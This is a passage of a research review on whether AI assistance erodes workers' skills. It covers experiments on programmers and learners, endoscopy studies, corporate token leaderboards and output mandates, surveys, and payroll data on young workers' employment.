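Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI hinders people who are still learning a skill, unlike the experienced endoscopists. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, though the result was unfavourable to such tools. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everybody had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request.

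Afterwards, all participants took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it, and could find errors in that code. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill people need most if their job is to check what an AI has written.

Anyone judging the two groups by finished work would have preferred the one with AI, because all 26 of its members completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second. But the AI group was not significantly faster on average, since some members spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

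Shen and Tamkin attribute the better learning in the group without AI to its mistakes. The typical member of that group ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, compared with one error for the typical member of the AI group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes the general point that people learn partly through the effortful parts of a task, so an assistant that removes the effort also removes some of the learning.

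Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
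| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows used the assistant and averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI, so they apparently learned just as much. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so spending longer on the code did not help by itself.

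These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result because the groups are tiny and their members chose how to use the AI. Someone who asks conceptual questions may be a better learner to begin with. Researchers would have to randomly assign how people use the AI to find out whether the method itself preserves learning.

The experiment covers about an hour of learning and a single quiz immediately afterwards. It does not show whether the programmers with AI would have caught up after a week of using Trio in a real job, where they would have had more reason to learn it. Some of these programmers noticed the problem and told the researchers that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding, which no one could have known from their perfect completion record.

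Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to keep people from using AI during a test. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who emailed staff an unsupervised skills test could expect some of them to use AI too, especially if their jobs seemed to depend on the score.

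### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few minutes with AI affect how well people work afterwards and how readily they give up. The researchers ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group could get correct answers on demand from an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

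| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the AI group. The group without AI therefore lost more of its weakest members, which raised its average.

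In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with three problems before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap in correct answers also held among people who had solved all three screening problems, with 78 percent correct in the AI group and 85 percent in the other. The evidence that people do worse is therefore firmer than the evidence that they give up sooner, although the reading experiment supports both.

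As with the programmers, the way people used the AI mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65 percent of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints got 76 percent, almost exactly the same as the group without AI. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant got 89 percent, far better than the group without AI, although both had practised unaided. So some of the difference between these kinds of user probably reflects who they were rather than how they used the AI.

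Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation for the fraction results is that the people without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems, with a correction after each mistake, while many in the AI group had not. Adults who learned fractions at school would not forget them in fifteen minutes, but most are rusty and improve with a little practice.

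Participants were given the final questions immediately after they lost access to the AI, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day. They also had less reason to avoid skipping questions than they would at work, because they were paid the same however many they solved. A claims handler who skipped a difficult file would have to explain why.

### Learners who kept what they gained

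There is also evidence that AI can improve people's later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six young endoscopists at one centre. Three had trained with detection software and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 procedures each endoscopist performed without AI. Those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The software-trained group also found nearly twice as many patients with sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook.

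Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every marked spot learns to inspect the bowel carefully, and may keep the habit without the marks. The doctors who had trained with AI took about a minute longer to examine each patient, although the times were missing for 38 percent of procedures.

The study compares only three doctors with three others, so it is weaker than its 6,000 patients might suggest. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and they had different mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. Individual differences that large could easily produce a five-point gap between two groups of three, whatever their training.

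Trainees using the detection software still did much of the work themselves, steering the camera and judging each mark. An assistant that gives a finished answer leaves the user less to learn from, unless the user asks how it got there. Research in schools supports this. Liu and colleagues note that Bastani and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 did less harm to students' later unaided mathematics scores when it guided them through the problems.

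Some experiments found no lasting benefit and no measured loss. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin describe, AI improved people's social-media posts, emails and performance reviews, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task they did alone. This result agrees with Wiles and colleagues' trial of consultants. Managers would therefore be mistaken to treat the improved output as evidence of growing skill.

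### How the tests compare

The tests differ in how long people used AI, whether they were doing real work, and whether they had the skill beforehand. The table includes a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates by Jošt and colleagues (2024), which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes. Students who relied more on AI while learning React, a tool for building web pages, acquired less skill. This correlation does not show that relying on AI reduced their learning, because students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more.

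| Study | Work | Time with AI | Skill tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Real patients | Up to 3 months | Old | Same doctors before and after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Real patients | About 70 to 310 procedures each | Old for six doctors, developing for seven | Same doctors before and after |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Real patients | Training of at least 500 procedures | New | Three doctors against three |
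| Jošt and colleagues | Student programming | 10 weeks | New | Heavier users against lighter ones |
| Shen and Tamkin | Set programming tasks | Up to 35 minutes | New | Random groups |
| Liu and colleagues | Set questions | About 10 to 15 minutes | Old, from school | Random groups |

The randomised experiments are the best evidence about cause, but their participants used AI for less than an hour. The studies that lasted for months observed real work but separated the effect of AI less cleanly from other changes. Testing the skill equation in Caosun and Aral's model would require both random assignment and months of real work, and none of the studies in the table combines them.

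The evidence that AI keeps people from forming skills is currently stronger than the evidence that it erodes skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin found a large difference between randomly assigned groups of adults learning something relevant to their work, although the result for trainee endoscopists suggests that the effect may depend on what the tool leaves people to do. For established professional skill, one study found a sizeable decline within three months, and another found no significant change after the AI was removed. The difference between these results may be due to attention, how much the doctors relied on the software, or chance.

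None of these studies varied the participants' incentives. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether or not their answers were right. The doctors were doing their ordinary jobs. The results therefore provide evidence on whether handing work to AI reduces practice and skill, but they don't show how much a target makes people hand over more work.

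Incentives could change the results in either direction. Paying Liu and colleagues' participants for correct answers might have kept them from skipping the final questions. A bonus for speed might have persuaded more of Shen and Tamkin's programmers to let the assistant write all the code, the fastest way to finish. Only four of the 24 they classified did so throughout. If the twelve who stayed engaged had done the same and learned as little as those four, the average quiz score of the 24 would have fallen from about 51 percent to 36 percent.

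## Company records of AI usage targets and output mandates

In 2025 and 2026, many technology companies began to count how much AI each person used, or to demand more finished work because AI was available. Journalists and researchers recorded how staff responded but did not test how well anyone worked without AI. Their records therefore mostly concern how targets lead people to hand work to AI, rather than whether those people then lose skill.

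Most of the usage metrics counted tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters long (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Staff called the habit of running up a high token count "tokenmaxxing".

### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

One Meta employee, acting independently, built a leaderboard of AI use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period it logged over 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per employee. Nobody could read that much text in a month, so autonomous software agents must have processed nearly all of it, which makes the total a poor measure of how much thinking people had handed over.

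The Information, a technology news site, reported on the leaderboard in April 2026, and two days later it was gone. According to a notice on the page, it was removed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down by choice, without the company asking. But Meta had given its staff reasons to want a high rank, which was an easy way to look like a top performer. As Munis reports, its head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it had introduced larger bonuses for top performers.

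In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes a long-serving Meta engineer who suspected that the company wanted heavy AI usage because records of it could help train Meta's next coding model. This was one person's guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that an employee built a leaderboard without being told to.

The pressure at Amazon came partly from an official target. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that the company wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. In The Decoder's summary of that report, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, staff describe raising their token counts by running needless tasks with an in-house tool for building AI agents.

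Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. Several did not believe it, and one said that managers were looking at the numbers anyway. Kerr's insurance staff responded to real stakes, but some Amazon employees changed what they did on the suspicion alone that the count mattered.

Amazon later closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank. In a statement quoted by Mediaweek, it said that a group of employees had created KiroRank to raise awareness of how AI could speed up work, and that it was never a formal or approved tool. Amazon told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told the news site 404 Media that they suspected it was closed because of cheating and expense. Some admitted to cheating themselves, one after managers had complained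 about their low AI use. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told staff that the leaderboard had raised costs because people had inflated their usage.

Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that Amazon also denied requiring teams to use AI or tracking individual use as a performance metric. The denial is hard to reconcile with the reported 80 percent target, although a target for developers as a group doesn't necessarily require every team to use AI.

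The evidence from Amazon is limited, despite the number of articles. The Decoder, heise and Fortune all rely on the Financial Times for their accounts of how staff behaved, while 404 Media found its own witnesses. The employees are anonymous, and none of the reports estimates how many of their colleagues did the same.

### Wasted tokens and lost practice

An employee who runs an agent on a pointless task overnight wastes the company's money but loses no practice, because nobody would have done that task by hand. Much of the leaderboard activity was like this. The high totals at Meta and Amazon are therefore not evidence that people were losing skill, or even delegating much of their real work.

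Some other ways of raising a count do take practice away. A software engineer at Microsoft told Gergely about asking AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, having it build prototypes of features nobody intended to use, and always giving work to the agent first, even when doing it by hand would have been much faster. The prototypes took away little practice, but the other two habits replaced reading and coding the engineer would otherwise have done.

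This engineer was fairly new to Microsoft, worried about keeping the job, and did not want to be seen as using too little AI. Newcomers have the most to learn from doing the work and may also feel least able to ignore a usage metric. One anonymous engineer's case cannot show how common this is, but it does separate the effect of the metric from the appeal of the tool, because the engineer delegated work to AI even when that took longer. The worker in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by contrast, delegates to save effort.

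At Salesforce, a tracking tool showed engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, which was $170 across two coding assistants at the time of Gergely's report. They could also look up any colleague's spending. Many aimed for slightly more than the average, some by asking the assistants for software unrelated to their jobs. If everyone aims slightly above the average, it keeps rising, even if nobody is trying to spend the most.

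Usage metrics can be justified while a tool is new. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering checked what the heaviest users were making. The company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete for first place. Gergely, whose evidence comes from the executive who ran the scheme, thinks this approach worked, partly because anyone wasting tokens for show would have had to explain it.

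Amazon has replaced its token count with a metric called "normalised deployments", which, according to heise, measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Pointless tasks should no longer raise a developer's score. But developers can now raise their scores only by using AI on the real work that keeps them in practice, so the new metric could reduce their practice more than the token count did.

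By September 2026 companies had begun to lose interest in rewarding token use, according to *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), an overview from IBM, which sells AI consulting. Bergmann attributes this to gaming of the metric, cost, security risks and the burden on experienced engineers who have to clean up AI-generated code, but does not list loss of skill as a reason.

### How quickly Uber noticed the bill

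Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools as much as possible and ranked teams by their usage on an internal leaderboard, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. In April, the company's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the year's AI budget was already gone. His disclosure prompted discussions across the company about what it was giving up to pay for tokens, including staff it might otherwise hire, according to Quartz (2026).

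In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that he could not yet connect the company's AI spending to more useful features for customers. By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*), about half a year into a new annual budget.

Uber reacted quickly because its AI supplier charged for every token and someone was responsible for the budget. If an insurer's claims handlers forgot how to settle claims, the company would not receive a bill showing the loss. Uber's executives also could not say how much the tokens had benefited customers, and they began asking publicly only after the budget had run out.

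A cost metric can therefore restrain delegation as well as encourage it, if it includes the price of the AI. That restraint weakens as tokens get cheaper. In August, Naga announced that Uber had cut its cost per token while quadrupling the number of employees who used the most advanced tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Naga did not say whether total use had risen or fallen. Naga also said that Uber had done this without restricting access. That seems to conflict with the spending cap, though a cap doesn't necessarily keep anyone from using the tools.

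### A company that set out to double its output

Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, has argued that companies should rank engineers by how much they produce instead of how many tokens they use. One mid-sized software company had already set an output target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months. He would measure this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged, or added to the product.

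*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an unnamed company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit how much AI its developers could use.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The mandate's measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who had none that month, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

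Very little of the increase came when the mandate was introduced. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with further use. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a typical developer's output to about one and a half times its earlier level. The size of the gain is uncertain. When they estimated a single average gain from adoption, it was 42 percent under their basic method but only 14 to 18 percent under two stricter ones, and neither of the lower figures was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows over time.

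The study does not estimate a separate effect of the mandate, because the mandate took effect for everyone on the same day. Many developers started using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, in the months after the mandate, but the tool had only just arrived, and better models followed. The study therefore shows that people with a target and unlimited AI came to delegate most of their coding, but not how much they would have delegated without the target. The anonymous engineers' accounts are better evidence on that question, because some of them said they used AI in order to be counted.

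He and colleagues also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. None of this shows that the added code was useful, and AI may simply write longer code for the same job.

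### From more code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their AI use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones, and measured coding activity by counting commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

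The gain shrank at each later stage. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of releases (versions published for people to use) by 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it, and AI does not easily replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other. Using the standard formula, and assuming that the two kinds of effort count equally and people do no more than before, I calculate that a 180 percent increase in AI effort raises output by about 24 percent. Under the same assumptions, no amount of AI could raise output by more than 26 percent.

 

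The formula also implies that, if human effort is the bottleneck, losing human skill would reduce the output of finished software more than losing AI would reduce the number of commits. A more hopeful explanation for some of the missing releases is that software takes time to finish and they have yet to come.

### Who reviewed the extra code

Review was the bottleneck at the company with the mandate. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

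| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | Near 0% | About 90% |
| Share that a human colleague reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

The target covered only merged pull requests, so it did not measure any of the changes in review. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it later handled about 310. Based on the shares in the table, the number that received a written comment from a human rose from 39 to about 65, so careful review did not decline in absolute terms. But the number that no human colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

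He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

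These measures would miss slower kinds of damage. A steady merge rate can mean that the code is good or that reviewers have become less strict. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code would be to maintain. Review is also one of the ways developers learn from each other, and authors learn nothing from an approval without a comment.

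Human review does not always decline when AI writes code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, human colleagues reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Similarly, at the company with the mandate, a developer's AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than their other changes in the same month. In both cases, whether code gets reviewed seems to depend more on who submits it, and how much they submit, than on whether AI wrote it. However, only 17 percent of the public pull requests had traces of AI by the end of the period, so those reviewers may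 not yet have faced the same volume of AI-written code.

### How much practice the developers had left

The records suggest that the company's developers wrote less code themselves as output doubled. If AI wrote about 90 percent of the 44.3 pull requests a month, developers wrote only four or five, down nearly four fifths from 21. Doubling output need not have reduced their practice, since they could have kept writing 21 a month and let AI write the rest.

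The true drop is probably smaller. Some developers were already using an AI coding tool in early 2025, when the company rarely applied the label, so some of the earlier work also had AI help. Developers also get some practice when they correct and reshape AI-written code. Even so, the figures are the best evidence in these company records for the second link in the chain, because they concern real work that people stopped doing themselves.

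Developers kept up their practice at reviewing better than their practice at writing code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the mandate, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These developers may have kept their reviewing skill even as their ability to write code declined, if the two skills are separate. But Bainbridge's account of operators would suggest that reviewing depends on having recently written code, in which case three careful reviews a month may not be enough to preserve the skill.

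Output rose steadily with continued AI use, which suggests that developers were learning something, perhaps how to give the tools better instructions. It is equally possible that developers who were already productive used AI more. In either case, the rise in output does not measure how well they would work without AI.

He et al. did not give anyone a coding or reviewing task without AI, and neither the mandate nor the leaderboards created comparable groups with different incentives. The 113 developers with no recorded AI use would make a poor comparison group for a skill test because they faced the same target as everyone else, about a third of them had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written, and the early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI. Showing that a target caused a loss of skill would require an experiment like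 the one Caosun and Aral propose with managers' bonuses.

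## Surveys and employment records

Several organisations have surveyed leaders and employees about whether AI is weakening skills at work. Payroll records show whether firms still hire the beginners who would have learned the work.

### Three surveys

Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, surveyed 70 senior leaders for the consulting firm BCG. Half said they were already seeing "de-skilling" in their organisations, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. With so few respondents, the true share of leaders who see de-skilling could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent, even if the sample was random.

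Between April and June 2026, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries and 1,500 personnel chiefs. Sixty percent of the employees worried that AI was eroding their skills. Three quarters of those, or 45 percent of all the employees, said AI had already eroded at least some of their skills, and they named critical thinking most often. Among the personnel chiefs, 46 percent listed skill erosion as a top concern.

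People Matters, a personnel-management news site, reports that IBM distinguishes skill erosion from a skills gap, in which people need to learn something new. It also reports that 80 percent of the organisations had a plan for reskilling staff. Such a plan addresses the gap, but a course on writing prompts will not keep a claims handler in practice at reading policies.

BSI, the British standards body, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine countries. ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* reports that 49 percent said AI had already reduced entry-level opportunities, and half saw it as a tool for cutting costs. The share who said it was helping to reduce headcount rose from 41 percent a year earlier to 54 percent. The earlier poll covered about 850 leaders in seven countries, so part of the rise may come from the different sample.

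Press accounts disagree about whom two of BSI's figures describe. TechRadar's *'The sentiment seems to be ‘adopt AI or die'* reports that 51 percent of employees often use AI without considering whether it is the best tool, and that 49 percent of junior staff are failing to develop essential skills. ITPro attributes both figures to business leaders, and describes the second as the share who *worry* that career starters are not learning. Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化* (2026), a Japanese report on the same survey, also treats the second figure as a concern of leaders. The ITPro and Mynavi News accounts are more credible, because BSI polled only leaders and did not measure the skills of any junior employee.

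Mynavi News also reports that 28 percent of the leaders, and 19 percent of those in Japan, said their companies already considered AI use in deciding pay or promotion. TechRadar gives the same 28 percent but refers to "their" pay, which could mean the leaders' own pay. On either reading, rewards for using AI seem to extend well beyond the technology companies with leaderboards. The figure does not show how large the rewards are or what counts as use.

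Staff may also face contradictory incentives. In the same survey, 42 percent of leaders said they would be less likely to promote an employee who submitted AI-generated work. A claims handler at a company that held both views would have an incentive to use the assistant heavily and hide how much of the decision it had written.

### Why belief in lost skill is weak evidence

People can lose a skill without noticing, as the accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study did. They can also think they have lost a skill when they are only out of the habit of using it. IBM's employees were judging their own critical thinking, which is harder to check than whether they can still prepare a tax report. They may also have read that AI weakens critical thinking, and a survey on the subject would remind them of it. Because the sample is large, IBM's 60 percent is a fairly precise estimate of how many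 such employees worry, but it doesn't measure how many have good reason to worry.

Leaders have even less direct evidence of skill, because they mostly see finished work. Nearly two thirds of BSI's respondents thought AI could help low-skilled employees hide their shortcomings. If the respondents are right, leaders cannot tell from the work how much skill went into it, and their impression that skills are declining is as unreliable as an impression that skills are holding steady.

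Much of what the leaders BCG surveyed described was behaviour that could occur even among people who can still find the faults in AI output. Almost 90 percent mentioned people relying on that output without challenging it, more than half a weaker sense of ownership, and 43 percent fewer constructive debates. Some employees may also stay silent out of fear. In IBM's survey, 41 percent of personnel chiefs believed that employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. To a manager, this fear would look much like lost judgement, but retraining would not fix it. BCG's most direct finding about skill was that 53 percent of leaders saw junior talent developing more slowly.

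The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the answers. BCG advises companies on AI and on managing people, and its article links to both services. IBM sells similar advice, and HCAMag's *Why CEOs expect the CHRO's influence to grow* quotes the partner who leads work on personnel technology at IBM's consulting arm. In ITWeb's *Businesses ‘sleepwalking’ into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness*, BSI promotes its help with AI governance alongside an earlier survey. The figures may still be accurate, but a firm that sells help with a problem has reason to ask about that problem and to publicise worrying answers.

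The surveys are more useful as evidence of what managers know. Many of these leaders had at least thought about the loss of skill, so it is hard to say they overlooked it, but they may lack the authority to act on it. The personnel chief is the executive most likely to worry about skill, yet IBM found that 46 percent of organisations did not involve theirs in defining their AI strategy.

### A saving now and a shortage later

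An organisation can run short of skill even if none of its staff forgets anything. If it hires fewer beginners, it will later have fewer experts, however well it trains the people it does hire. Hiring fewer beginners helps it meet a cost target immediately, because beginners draw salaries and take up colleagues' time while they learn.

Suppose a large insurer hires 20 trainee claims handlers a year. Half leave within five years, and the other ten become senior handlers and stay for another 20 years. The company therefore has 200 senior handlers, with ten retiring and ten replacing them each year. It now cuts hiring to ten trainees a year after buying an AI assistant that does most of their work.

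| Years after the cut | Senior handlers if hiring stays at 10 a year | Senior handlers if hiring returns to 20 in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 175 | 175 |
| 15 | 150 | 150 |
| 25 | 100 | 150 |
| 35 | 100 | 200 |

The company saves ten starting salaries in the first year, and its number of senior handlers doesn't fall for five years because trainees it had already hired are still replacing those who retire. If it notices the shortage in year 10 and restores the old rate of hiring, the number of seniors keeps falling for another five years. Because 20 trainees a year are only enough to replace the people who retire, the number then stays at 150 for a decade, and most managers would have changed jobs long before the end of it.

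Catrinescu's model of juniors and seniors has a similar delay. Whether the shortage does any harm depends on how much senior work remains. If AI could do half of that work by year 25, the insurer would need only 100 senior handlers and would have judged its hiring correctly, though probably by luck.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary without new data, argues that hiring fewer juniors is rational for a single firm but harmful if every firm does it. One insurer can hire experienced claims handlers from its competitors, but if no insurer trains beginners, there will eventually be no experienced handlers to hire. The commentary calls this a coordination failure that no firm can solve alone. It adds that some expertise cannot be hired from other firms, because people acquire it through years of junior work with one firm's clients and history.

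AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers by making them useful sooner. The same commentary describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34 percent and made little difference to the most experienced. But the gain may let a firm handle the same number of calls with fewer beginners, so firms could hire more beginners or fewer.

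Some employers are planning to hire more. IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. ITPro reports that the research firm Gartner expects companies that expected too much of AI to go through rounds of "corrective hiring". Rehiring experienced people would help these companies quickly if those people were still in practice, but beginners would take as long to train as before.

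### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to see whether employers were hiring fewer young people. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

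Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were about 89 at the end in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest. Because 89 is 19 percent below 110, the study's best-known figure is that employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be had it kept pace with the rest. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, not from falling employment in the exposed ones.

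Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap for young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. The second route to lost capability would produce the same pattern in its early years.

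They also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to group occupations by how people use AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

The study also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Employers may therefore be seeking people with experience while offering fewer beginners the chance to gain it. If experts were already scarce, their pay would probably be rising, but the study found little change in base pay. It did not count bonuses or shares, which make up much of the pay in some senior jobs.

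Brookings describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that compared firms directly, using résumés and job postings covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with those that did not, mostly without layoffs, and their senior employment hardly changed. This comes closer to linking AI to an employer's decision, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and one already trying to cut costs might both buy the tools and stop hiring.

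### The dispute over causes

Critics challenged the Stanford finding as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not establish what AI caused.

The business cycle is another possible explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies under pressure often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of generative AI, since ChatGPT was not released until 30 November that year. But the gap has continued to widen, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. It also persists when Brynjolfsson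 and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation.

Remote work could produce a similar pattern, because many jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less supervision. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, using occupational data that included figures from Lambert and Schindler (2026), and the gap remained. They say remote work would not naturally explain why the declines are concentrated where AI automates tasks. But it would explain the age difference quite well, and the two causes could reinforce each other if AI answers the questions that a remote beginner would once have asked a colleague.

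The gap shrinks more when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, who tend to work in the jobs most exposed to AI. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

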